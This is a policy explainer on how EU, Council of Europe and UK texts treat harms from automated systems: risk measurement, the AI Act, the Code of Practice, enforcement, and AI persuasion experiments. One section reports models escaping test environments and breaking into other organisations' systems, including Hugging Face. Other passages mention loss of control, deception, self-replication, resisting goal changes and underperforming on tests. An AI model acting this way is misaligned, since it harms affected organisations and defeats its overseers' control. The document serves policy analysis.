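# Disinformation, Cyberattacks, Biological Weapons and Other Risks of Automated Systems in European Policy

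## What is an automated system, and what does it mean to call one risky?

An automated system is software or a machine that produces decisions, content or actions with little or no human input at the time. Examples include a program that calculates a housing benefit, a car that keeps itself in lane and a chatbot that writes a letter. Governments and companies have run such systems for decades, many of them without any artificial intelligence (AI). Laws and public bodies in the European Union, the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the EU) and the United Kingdom now identify a wide range of harms from these systems. The harms include dangerous or mistaken decisions, disinformation, fraud with faked voices, cyberattacks, help with biological weapons, and AI that its operators can no longer control. They arise in very different ways, and the evidence is much better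 for some than for others, so comparing them requires some shared vocabulary.

### Kinds of system

Rule-based software, such as a spreadsheet that adds up household bills, follows instructions that people wrote out in full. In machine learning, developers supply examples and let the program find the pattern. To build a spam filter, people label thousands of emails as spam or not spam, and the program adjusts itself until it reproduces their labels and can sort new mail. The filter counts as narrow because it does one job.

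Generative AI produces new text, images, sound, video or code on request. For example, an app can turn a typed description into a picture for a birthday card. The EU's AI Act of 2024 uses the term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can do a wide range of tasks and fit into many products. The model behind ChatGPT, for instance, can draft a cover letter, explain a tax form and correct computer code. An AI agent is a model that uses tools to pursue a goal, taking many steps without a person directing each one. An agent asked to arrange a train journey searches timetables, compares fares, fills in the form and pays.

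These classes overlap. ChatGPT is generative and general-purpose, and it works as an agent once it can operate a browser. A voice-cloning tool is generative but narrow. Biology models are harder to classify, and can fairly be described as either general-purpose or specialised. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, counts models that predict protein structure as general-purpose because scientists can adapt them to related tasks, such as finding where a drug molecule would bind. Its glossary, however, describes AI tools for biology as specialised.

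The line between ordinary software and AI is also unclear. The AI Act's definition depends on whether a system "infers" how to produce its outputs. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude standard spreadsheets, database filters, a program that uses last week's average temperature as its forecast for tomorrow, and a chess program that searches through moves with a fixed scoring formula. They include early medical expert systems, which reason from rules that doctors supplied. Neither the chess program nor the expert system learns from data, and it is hard to see a deep difference between them. The Commission accepts that no exhaustive list is possible and that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the definition. If a computer wrongly refuses someone's benefit claim, the label may decide which law applies, but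 the person loses the same amount of money either way.

### Hazard, harm and risk

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm is actual injury, loss or damage. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) gives an example in which the hazard is a model with capabilities relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, the event is the release of a CBRN agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin treats the model's capability as a hazard because the same knowledge of biology serves medical research. Someone has to want the weapon, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory before the hazard leads to harm.

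The usual way to quantify risk is to multiply the probability of each possible outcome over some period by its harm and add up the results. *CENTRY* (2026) builds on the definition used by the US standards agency NIST and concludes that a model's risk is not fixed, but can change with the conditions of its use.

Averages of this kind don't distinguish frequent small harms from rare catastrophic ones, a difference that matters a great deal for policy. Suppose one system kills one person every year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing a million people. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but few governments would treat them alike. The evidence would also differ, because the first system causes a death to count every year, while the second would almost certainly cause none for decades, even if the estimate were ten times too low.

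*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) splits the risk of deliberate attacks into four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 200 criminal groups each attempt a fraud five times a year, 2 attempts in 100 succeed, and each success costs the victim €50,000. That makes 1,000 attempts, 20 successes and €1 million in losses. An AI tool that raises the success rate to 3 in 100 adds €500,000 in losses. A tool that leaves the success rate unchanged but lets each group try fifty times a year adds €9 million. A test of the tool's skill would detect the first increase but not the second.

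Murray and colleagues make roughly this complaint about the safety frameworks of leading AI companies, which set limits on what a model can do but do not measure the resulting risk. They contrast this with aviation, where US rules require that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours, but nobody can yet state a comparable figure for a chatbot.

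### Three routes to harm

Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of general-purpose AI by how the harm comes about. Misuse is harm that a person does on purpose with the system's help, such as a fraudster cloning a daughter's voice to ask her parents for money. A malfunction is a failure of the system itself, such as a chatbot inventing a safe dose for a medicine. Effects of wide deployment need neither a villain nor a fault. They come from many people and institutions using such systems at once, and the review's examples are lost jobs and a weakening of people's habit of thinking for themselves. (Bengio and colleagues call these "systemic risks", a phrase that the AI Act uses differently, for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models.)

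The review concerns general-purpose AI, but its scheme fits older automation just as well. A scoring program that flags honest benefit claimants as cheats is malfunctioning. A system that ranks posts by how long they hold people's attention may work as its owner intends and still change what a whole country reads.

The routes can overlap, according to the review itself. If one widely used model has a flaw, hospitals, banks and schools that depend on it can all fail together, which is a malfunction made worse by wide deployment. Loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop or correct it, is also classed as a malfunction, even though a system would need considerable skill to do this. Chin addresses this by separating two questions that the word "malfunction" combines: whether anyone intended the harm, and whether the system failed at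 something people wanted or succeeded at something they did not want. A lane-keeping system that misses a faded road marking and an agent that evades its operators both do unintended harm, but making the system more capable would tend to fix the first problem and could worsen the second.

### Uplift and marginal risk

Criminals wrote phishing emails long before chatbots, and public libraries hold much of what is known about biology. Researchers therefore measure what AI contributes by comparing what people can do with it to what they could do anyway. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than with the tools they would otherwise have, usually the internet. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what already exists.

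Suppose 6 in 100 people complete a harmful task using only the internet, and 9 in 100 complete it using the internet and AI. Researchers could accurately report this result as a ratio or as a difference. The ratio is 1.5, which a headline might report as "50% more likely to succeed". The difference is three percentage points, or about one extra success for every 33 people given the AI. If the success rates were instead 6 and 9 in 100,000, the ratio would still be 1.5, but there would be only one extra success for about every 33,000 people given the AI.

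Medical researchers faced this problem first. *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT checklist for reporting clinical trials, recommends giving both the relative and the absolute effect, since a ratio alone overstates an effect when the outcome is rare. The ratio is still useful because it tends to vary less from one population to another. Yet reviews cited in *Protocol for a review of statistical methods used to estimate risk ratios* found that only 8 to 20% of published trials reported both figures.

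*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) turned the idea of marginal risk into a procedure for AI. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what the model adds, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions. The paper applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Four of them, on phishing, cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons, offered no evidence of added risk. The paper notes that this does not make them wrong. They showed that a model could produce something dangerous but did not compare it with what was already available.

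The measured increase in risk then depends on the baseline, and people disagree about where to set it. If companies compare each new model with the last one, the success rate in the invented example could climb from 6 to 7, 8 and 9 in 100 even though each release added only one point. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of this slippery slope and prefers a comparison with standard tools such as internet search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults Microsoft's safety framework on similar grounds. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools already available, including open-weight models, so the risk it will accept depends partly on what its rivals have released. A baseline without AI avoids this problem, but it measures what AI as a whole has added, rather than what one more release would add.

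Organizations have used the word "uplift" to mean different things, so their uplift figures should not be compared directly. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that the research institute RAND applied the term to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) linked it to harmful tasks by bad actors, and OpenAI, which rarely used it, meant improvement from one model version to the next.

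### Five kinds of evidence

Capability tests put a model through set tasks, such as exam questions or an attack on a simulated computer network. They can show that a model is able to do something under test conditions, but not how often anyone will use it that way or whether it would work outside the test. Scores can also overstate or understate a model's ability. Bengio and colleagues describe models that reach right answers on multiple-choice tests by shortcuts, and experiments in which models performed below their real ability. They also cite a study of models that developers had tuned to sound warm. These models' error rates rose by 10 to 30 percentage points on matters such as conspiracy theories and medical advice, while their scores on standard tests barely changed.

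A trial with human participants assigns people at random to work with or without AI. A well-run trial can show that the AI caused the difference in results, but only for those people, that task and that version of the model. Trials are often too small. If the invented trial had enrolled 100 people in each group, 6 successes without AI and 9 with it would be compatible with any effect from a drop of about four percentage points in the success rate to a rise of about ten. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true difference between 6% and 9%, a trial would need about 1,200 people in each group at the conventional statistical threshold, and about 2,000 at the stricter one that *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets for new claims. It is also getting harder to keep the comparison group from using AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for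 reporting tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines now contain AI and that participants may use a chatbot after hours. Both would usually make the measured uplift too small.

Incident reports, which public databases collect mostly from the news, can show that a harm has happened and how, but not how common it is. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes a series of filters that an event must pass to enter a database. For instance, someone must recognise that AI caused the harm, and someone must report it. If half of all cases pass one filter, half of those pass the next and a fifth of those pass the last, the database holds 5% of what happened. Some kinds of cases are also more likely to be missing than others. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes a tilt towards large, English-speaking companies,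 which makes it harder to judge harm in countries such as Portugal or Poland. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms, such as growing dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

Threat intelligence consists of accounts by companies and security agencies of what attackers have done. It can reveal real operations that no outsider would see, but not those that went undetected. Counts are especially easy to misread. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) observes that a company that spends more on detection finds more violations, so a high number of banned accounts may reflect thorough detection as much as abuse. It also notes that such figures mix harm done with harm prevented. Threat intelligence is even more limited for open-weight models, because the developer ordinarily cannot see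 what people do with copies on their own machines.

Analysts rely on expert judgement where they have no measurements. Experts can give a reasoned estimate, with a range of uncertainty, for an event that has never happened, but their judgement cannot confirm that the estimate is right. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, describes a common approach in which analysts take the baseline risk from historical data and ask experts how far a given test score should shift it. Murray and colleagues use a version of this approach, asking each expert for a most likely value and an interval and combining the answers in a computer simulation. They prefer numbers to words like "significantly" because numbers can be shown to be wrong. If a model of cybercrime predicts a tenfold rise in losses and annual losses stay flat, its makers know to look for the mistake. Modellers have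 much less data for checking predictions about biological weapons. The lack of attacks in recent years limits how high the baseline risk can be, but how far AI might raise it is still largely a matter of judgement.

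## Which harms do European laws and institutions name?

No single European text lists every harm from automated systems. The EU's AI Act comes closest, with harms described in its bans, an annex of sensitive uses, a definition and a long explanatory recital, and a voluntary code alongside them. These parts bind different people and took effect at different times. Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, contrasts the Act with the ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations that most other regulators had issued.

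### From uses to models

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021 to regulate AI according to how it is used. The same face-matching program could be free of duties when it unlocks a phone, subject to heavy duties when border guards use it to identify migrants, and illegal when police use it to scan a crowd for no permitted reason. The duties depended on the system's "intended purpose", which its maker states in the instructions and marketing. This approach works for exam-marking software but works badly for a model that can mark exams, write malware and plan a holiday, because the maker has no single purpose to state.

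In *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, Bertuzzi (2026) traces the change to ChatGPT, whose launch in late 2022 persuaded lawmakers to cover the underlying models as well. The member states had started earlier, since their negotiating position of 6 December 2022, agreed within a week of the launch, already had a chapter on general-purpose AI. But ChatGPT made the question urgent, and in June 2023 the European Parliament proposed duties for what it called foundation models. The final deal of December 2023 kept the rules on uses and added a separate chapter on general-purpose models. The Act became law in June 2024 and entered into force on 1 August that year.

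The Act assigns different duties to providers and deployers. A provider develops a system or model and puts it on the market, and a deployer uses a system in the course of its work. A company that sells CV-sorting software is a provider, and a shop that screens applicants with it is a deployer.

### Banned practices

Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits practices that lawmakers judged unacceptable regardless of safeguards. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists nine. Providers may not sell and deployers may not use AI that manipulates or deceives people in ways that cause significant harm, or that exploits weaknesses due to age, disability or poverty. The Act also forbids social scoring, where behaviour in one part of life brings unjustified penalties in another, and using a person's profile alone to predict that they will commit a crime.

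Most of the other bans concern faces and bodies. They cover scraping the internet or CCTV to build face-recognition databases, reading emotions at work or in school, inferring traits such as religion or sexual orientation from biometric data, and live face recognition by police in public places. Police may use live recognition for a few purposes, such as finding missing people or preventing a terrorist attack. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the law in July 2026 to extend the bans, from 2 December 2026, to tools that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

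Several of these bans are narrower than their short titles suggest. The manipulation ban applies only when a system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm, so it probably wouldn't cover a chatbot that repeats a false claim about a politician. The crime-prediction ban still allows police to use software that supports an assessment based on facts about an actual offence. None of the nine bans mentions weapons or hacking.

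The EU AI Act's first eight bans took effect in February 2025. A year later, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* found that no authority had announced any action under them. It also described responsibility as scattered, with different authorities in charge of different bans. The lack of announced cases could mean that companies dropped the forbidden products or that nobody was looking for them.

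### High-risk uses and labels

Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI, which are legal but bring special duties. It covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. The entry on essential services, for instance, includes deciding who receives public benefits, scoring people's creditworthiness, pricing life and health insurance, and ranking emergency calls. The entry on democratic processes includes AI intended to influence how people vote, but excludes software that campaign staff use to plan their work. Because this entry depends on what the AI is intended to do, a general chatbot does not become high-risk when a propagandist writes posts with it.

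AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices, lifts and toys, can also count as high-risk. This applies when the AI is a safety component and the product needs an outside check before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

The high-risk rules mostly address malfunctions. The European Union's amendment describes their targets as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy or robustness, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency. Providers must manage those risks, check their data, keep technical records and design the system so that a person can oversee it. Deployers must assign someone competent to oversee it.

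The Act's high-risk rules have exceptions. A provider whose product falls under Annex III can conclude that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs a narrow clerical step, but must document that reasoning and register the system. The 2026 amendment clarifies that AI in a regulated product is not a safety component if it only adds convenience or efficiency and its failure would not endanger anyone. The amendment also moved machinery to a second list of products, to which most of the Act does not apply directly. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. Cars and aircraft were on that second list from the start, so vehicle law is the main source of safety rules for a lane-keeping system.

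Article 50 deals with deception. Providers of generative systems must put machine-readable marks in the text, images, sound and video their systems produce, and deployers must disclose deepfakes. Its recital mentions misinformation, fraud, impersonation and consumer deception, and is the Act's clearest reference to fraud. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) describes the gaps that researchers see. People acting for purely personal reasons have no labelling duty, and the duty is lighter for evidently satirical or artistic work. Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, told Soares that a post can be obvious satire where it first appears but stop being obvious when someone reposts it elsewhere.

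### Systemic risk

The chapter on general-purpose models relies on a different idea, systemic risk, which the European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) define in point 65. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because of actual or foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The damage must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the model. A model that lets thousands of amateurs break into hospital networks would plausibly meet this definition, but a shop's chatbot that insults a customer does not.

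For examples, lawyers turn to the European Commission's *Recital 110*. Recitals explain a law and guide judges, but impose no duties of their own. This one begins with broad effects, such as major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then lists dangers that international discussions had identified:

- lower barriers to making or using CBRN weapons
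- help with finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities
- control of physical systems and interference with critical infrastructure
- unintended problems of control, and models that copy themselves or train other models
- bias and discrimination
- disinformation and loss of privacy
- chain reactions that could affect a whole city or field of activity

The definition and the recital do not fit together perfectly. The recital includes discrimination, but it is hard to see why discrimination would be specific to the most advanced capabilities, since old scoring software and small chatbots can also discriminate. One could reply that bias in an advanced model is a different kind of problem because it may affect decisions by thousands of employers and lenders at once. Which reading prevails determines whether a company such as OpenAI must treat bias in its best model as a systemic risk or can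 leave it to the rules on high-risk uses.

Regulators can apply the test in Article 51 of the AI Act before anyone has studied a model's behaviour. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, or floating-point operations. A chip that performs a thousand trillion calculations a second would need more than 300 years to reach that number, and ten thousand such chips would need about twelve days. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below the threshold.

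Computing power is easy to count but is a poor measure of danger. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code of Practice's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. In a statement at the start of *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years, and they wanted the Commission to raise it or add tests of capability. The threshold could also miss dangerous models, since a specialised biology model may use far less computing and may not count as general-purpose at all.

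### The Code of Practice

Article 55 obliges providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It does not explain how, so independent experts wrote a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, according to Soares, while X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with the Act and show in another way that it does.

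Signatories must always assess the following risks, whatever they think of their likelihood:

- **CBRN.** The model could significantly lower the barriers to a CBRN attack or accident, or make one much worse.
- **Loss of control.** The Code links this to deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals, among other things.
- **Cyber offence.** The model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure, for example by automating the search for vulnerabilities.
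- **Harmful manipulation.** The model could help someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations, or of people who make important decisions, through persuasion, deception or personal targeting.

Much of what people call disinformation fits only loosely under the Code's category of harmful manipulation. That category covers strategic efforts at scale, especially those that work through long conversations and that their targets cannot easily detect. A fake photograph of a flooded street, shared for attention, would not qualify. Neither would a cloned voice used to defraud one pensioner, though a provider could still identify fraud through the Code's open-ended search for other risks.

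The provider starts that search by listing possible risks under five broad headings: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It draws on research, what it knows about its own and similar models, past incidents and warnings from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then considers each risk's nature, including whether the risk grows with the model's capability or reach, how fast it would unfold, whether it could cascade and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers possible sources, such as the model's tendencies and its access to tools. Finally, it decides which risks meet the Act's definition.

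A provider might worry about its model giving bad medical advice. This risk falls under public health, and the model reaches an enormous number of people. But weaker models give bad advice too, perhaps more of it, so the provider might conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and leave it off the list. Another provider could reason that people trust the stronger model more, and include the risk. Under the Code, the company decides first, and the AI Office can dispute its decision.

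Once a risk is on the list, the provider builds scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model and compares the results with the criteria it set in advance for acceptable risk. If the risk is too high, the provider adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. All of this must be done before the model goes on the market. The Code also invokes the precautionary principle for risks where the data are too poor for a full assessment. This matters most for biological weapons and loss of control, where the aim is to act before any harm has occurred.

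### What the Act leaves out

The AI Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs it. A military drone that selects its own targets is therefore exempt, but a general-purpose model that a company sells to the public is covered even if an army also buys it. If police later use a military surveillance system for civilian work, the Act applies to that use. Some of the most dangerous automated systems in Europe are thus subject only to national law and the international law of war.

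Article 2 also exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market. Lawmakers wanted to leave room for experiments, but they seem to have assumed that tests would stay in the laboratory, which proved wrong in 2026.

### Lists outside the AI Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, uses "systemic risk" in a third sense. Very large platforms and search engines must assess how their services, including their ranking algorithms, spread illegal content or affect fundamental rights, elections, public debate and health. This duty covers the system from the previous section that ranks posts by how long they hold attention. The European Union's amendment connects the two laws. For AI inside a very large platform, the platform's existing risk assessment is the starting point, and the Commission supervises both.

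The Council of Europe names harms close to its mandate. Its Framework Convention on AI, opened for signature in September 2024, addresses harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention binds the states that ratify it but does not cover national defence. In October 2020, the Council's Parliamentary Assembly, whose resolutions are not binding, pointed to the use of AI to interfere in elections, shape public opinion and watch citizens. The United Kingdom has no counterpart to the AI Act. Its AI Security Institute tests advanced models but, as the Code's chairs note, has no regulation to enforce.

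Cyberattacks became a higher priority for the EU in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking skills. European bodies had no right to examine it. Pisonero Hernández reported for the news agency Agence Europe that Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to the model. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said that from August 2026 companies would have to provide information and, where necessary, access to their models.

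On 7 July the European Commission presented an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. *New EU plan to address the risks and opportunities of advanced AI* (2026) names three dangers: AI that finds vulnerabilities, AI that automates attacks, and a large increase in the speed and scale of incidents. The plan promises a European capacity to evaluate models, a secure platform for testing on simulated networks, and agreed terms on which public and private organisations can use the most advanced models for defence. It also urges operators to use AI to fix flaws faster. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Virkkunen argued that a major vulnerability can cost over €1 million on the grey market, whereas AI can produce an exploit in minutes or hours for the price of computing time. Her comparison illustrates why the problem is urgent, but it does not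 measure actual attacks.

Under these texts, a few AI model companies must prevent catastrophic misuse, while a very large number of ordinary firms and public bodies must prevent bad decisions.

| Harm | Text that names it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Help with CBRN weapons | Recital 110; Code of Practice | Providers of models with systemic risk, through Article 55 |
| Cyberattacks | Recital 110; Code of Practice; July 2026 plan | The same providers; the plan binds no company |
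| Loss of control | Recital 110; Code of Practice | The same providers |
| Manipulation and disinformation | Article 5 for manipulation that causes significant harm; Annex III for tools meant to sway votes; recital 110; Code of Practice; Digital Services Act | Providers and deployers, according to the use; providers of models with systemic risk; very large platforms |
| Fraud and impersonation with deepfakes | Article 50 and its recital | Providers, who mark content; deployers, who disclose it |
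| Sexual deepfakes and child abuse material | Article 5, as amended in 2026 | Providers and deployers |
| Social scoring, crime prediction and intrusive biometrics | Article 5; Annex III | Providers and deployers, including police |
| Wrong or unfair decisions on work, school, credit, benefits or asylum | Annex III | Providers and deployers, from December 2027 |
| Injury from faulty products or infrastructure | Annex I for products; Annex III for infrastructure | Providers and deployers, from August 2028 for products and December 2027 for infrastructure |

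### Which rules came first

The dates in the last rows come from a recent European Union amendment. It postponed the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The EU's stated reason is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that should supervise them.

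The rules on general-purpose models took effect on schedule. Providers have had duties since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The EU can therefore already fine OpenAI for failing to assess whether a model might help someone build a weapon. But it cannot yet use the Act's high-risk rules against a company whose software wrongly rejects job applicants, which is the kind of case the 2021 proposal was written for.

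Older narrow systems get even more time. If a system is on the market before its new date, the high-risk rules apply only after its design changes significantly. A bank that buys a credit-scoring program in early 2027 and never substantially changes it could stay outside the rules permanently. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so an unchanged program that scores benefit claims could run for almost four more years without meeting the rules.

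Other laws still protect people during the postponement. The EU's data protection law has restricted fully automated decisions with serious effects since 2018, and discrimination law and the rules on medical devices and vehicles continue to apply. The postponement mainly affects the duty to prevent errors, rather than the remedies available after they occur.

General-purpose models also have a transition period. The AI Office starts supervising models released before 2 August 2025 only in August 2027, as The Star's *EU transparency rules for general-purpose AI take effect* (2025) explained. This exception matters less each month because companies replace their leading models quickly.

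### The AI Office at work

The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of a model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict the model's availability in the EU. Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Detailed rules on evaluations and on proceedings that may lead to a fine entered into force on 10 August 2026.

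Reports of the Office's size seem to disagree because they count different people. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a figure of 36 for the unit that evaluates models. Two days later, a Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance. The 36 and the 38 probably describe the same unit. The Commission has also proposed 38 new enforcement posts, separate from the 38 existing AI safety staff. These posts depend on the EU's 2027 budget, but Fortune (2026) described them as an expansion already under way.

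The Office is small for its task by any of these counts. The chairs of the Code's safety chapter had called for 100 people in the safety unit and 200 to implement the Act overall. With limited staff, the Office's priorities matter. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' risk management, wants it to concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models. But Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warned in Bertuzzi's article against devoting all the Office's resources to hacking and loss of control.

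The Office used its new powers within a month. On 29 August it sent two sets of formal information requests, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. The smaller set went to makers of some of the most advanced models and concerned security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. The larger set concerned copyright and transparency, and went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data and had not joined informal talks with the Office. A company that ignores a request or answers it misleadingly risks a fine, even if its model is safe.

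### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The hardest case so far concerns events that predate the enforcement powers. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems, including those of the AI model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the Office also convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts, to discuss incidents of loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

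The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European organisations and how the companies had changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reported two requests to each company, with replies on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed sources who said formal proceedings could open that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies, as Stanciuc (2026) again reported on 6 December in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. It had announced neither formal proceedings nor any finding of a breach, although headlines had referred to an investigation since October.

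The companies have a serious legal defence, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market, and these incidents happened during tests. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official accepted that the Office will not apply the rules to the testing phase, but said they begin to apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as with Hugging Face.

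That reading makes sense as policy, since the Act would otherwise not cover a loss of control when it occurred, but the text supports it less well. The Act defines placing on the market as making something available commercially for the first time, and breaking into a server does not make a model commercially available. The exemption does exclude "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase refers to deliberate trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned these break-ins.

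Article 55 may offer a stronger argument, because it requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing a model as well as from selling or using it. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The escape would then be evidence that a company had not met this requirement beforehand, and the Commission would not need to show that the escape itself put anything on the market. But Article 55 applies only to providers of models that the Act covers, and the companies could answer that an unreleased model was not yet covered.

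Much then depends on which models were involved. According to Stan, one of OpenAI's two models was its flagship, Sol. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI would have difficulty invoking the exemption for pre-market testing for it, unless the test version differed enough to count as a separate model. The company would have a much better case for an unreleased model. A fine or an order from the Commission could bring the question before the EU's Court of Justice.

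## Does AI-made disinformation change what people believe or how they vote?

Disinformation is false or misleading content that somebody spreads on purpose, and misinformation is the same content spread without that intent. Experiments show that AI can shift people's stated political opinions, often by more than a conventional advert does. No study has shown that AI-made material changed the result of a European election. Both can be true because a campaign also involves other work, some of which has always been harder than persuasive writing.

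### The steps of a campaign

Suppose a foreign government wants fewer Spaniards to support aid for Ukraine. It has to pay someone to write articles and posts in convincing Spanish, and it needs accounts and websites to publish them. Real people then have to see the material, and some of them have to change their minds. To affect how they vote, that change has to last until an election and outweigh their views on other issues, such as rents and wages.

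AI has made disinformation much cheaper to write. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues studied a Russian-backed propaganda site that adopted generative AI. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that the site published significantly more and its articles stayed as credible and persuasive as before. AI also helps operators run accounts by supplying portraits, biographies and small talk, but they still need phone numbers, internet addresses and profiles that the platform has not already blocked.

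Getting content seen is harder to automate than writing it. Bengio and colleagues point out that distributing content often costs more than producing it. In an invented example, if a campaign spends €10,000 on writing and €90,000 on adverts, influencers and fake followers, using AI to write for free would cut its total costs by only a tenth. Most experiments avoid the problem of distribution by paying people to take part, so their results concern whether content changes people's minds once they see it.

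### Experiments on persuasion

The best-known comparison of AI text with real propaganda is *How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 8,221 American adults. According to their summary for Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, the researchers chose six English articles from covert campaigns originating in Russia or Iran and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, write its own versions.

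Among people who read nothing, 24.4% agreed with an article's main claim, according to Vice's *AI-Generated Propaganda Is Just as Persuasive as the Real Thing*. Agreement was 47.4% among people who read the real propaganda and 43.5% among those who read GPT-3's version. The AI text therefore had about five-sixths of the effect, with very little human work. (Bengio and colleagues list a slightly larger gain for the AI text, 21.2 percentage points instead of 19.1.)

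These readers had not chosen the articles, nobody argued the other side, and the researchers asked for their opinion immediately afterwards. Far fewer people would probably believe the same articles if they came across them online. But both kinds of text had the same advantages, so the comparison between them is fair, and it shows that even an early model could nearly match professional propagandists.

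A chatbot can also answer objections. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested how much chatbots change political opinions, using 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 models and 707 political issues. Several of the researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to change their minds, and then rated the statement again. The researchers measured the effect as the difference between these final ratings and those of people who had no persuasive chat.

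The average effect was 9.4 points. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o reached 11.8 points, which Bengio and colleagues round to 12. A 200-word message from GPT-4o that people could not reply to had about 70% of the effect of a chat with it. For the larger GPT-4.5, the message had about two-thirds of the effect of a chat.

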